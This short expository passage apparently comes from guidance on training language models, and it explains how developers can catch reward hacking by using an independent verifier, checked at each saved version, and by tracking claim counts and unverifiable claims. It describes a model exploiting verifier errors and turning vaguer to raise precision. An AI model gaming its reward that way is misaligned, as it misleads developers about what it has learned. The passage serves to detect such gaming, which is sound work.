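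Developers can detect many failures by having a separate verifier score a sample of answers throughout training. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the answers to 1,000 training questions at each saved version of the model, which showed when GPT-4o's assessments began to diverge from the reward. The separate verifier should not supply any of the reward, or the model may learn to exploit its errors too. It should also differ in its model, tools or sources from the one that supplies the reward, because verifiers that share a weakness will miss the same problem.

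For factual answers, the developer should also track the number of claims per answer, the share that tools can't check and the share for which the search was inconclusive. If precision rises while answers become shorter or vaguer, the model may have learned to avoid risky claims without learning more facts.
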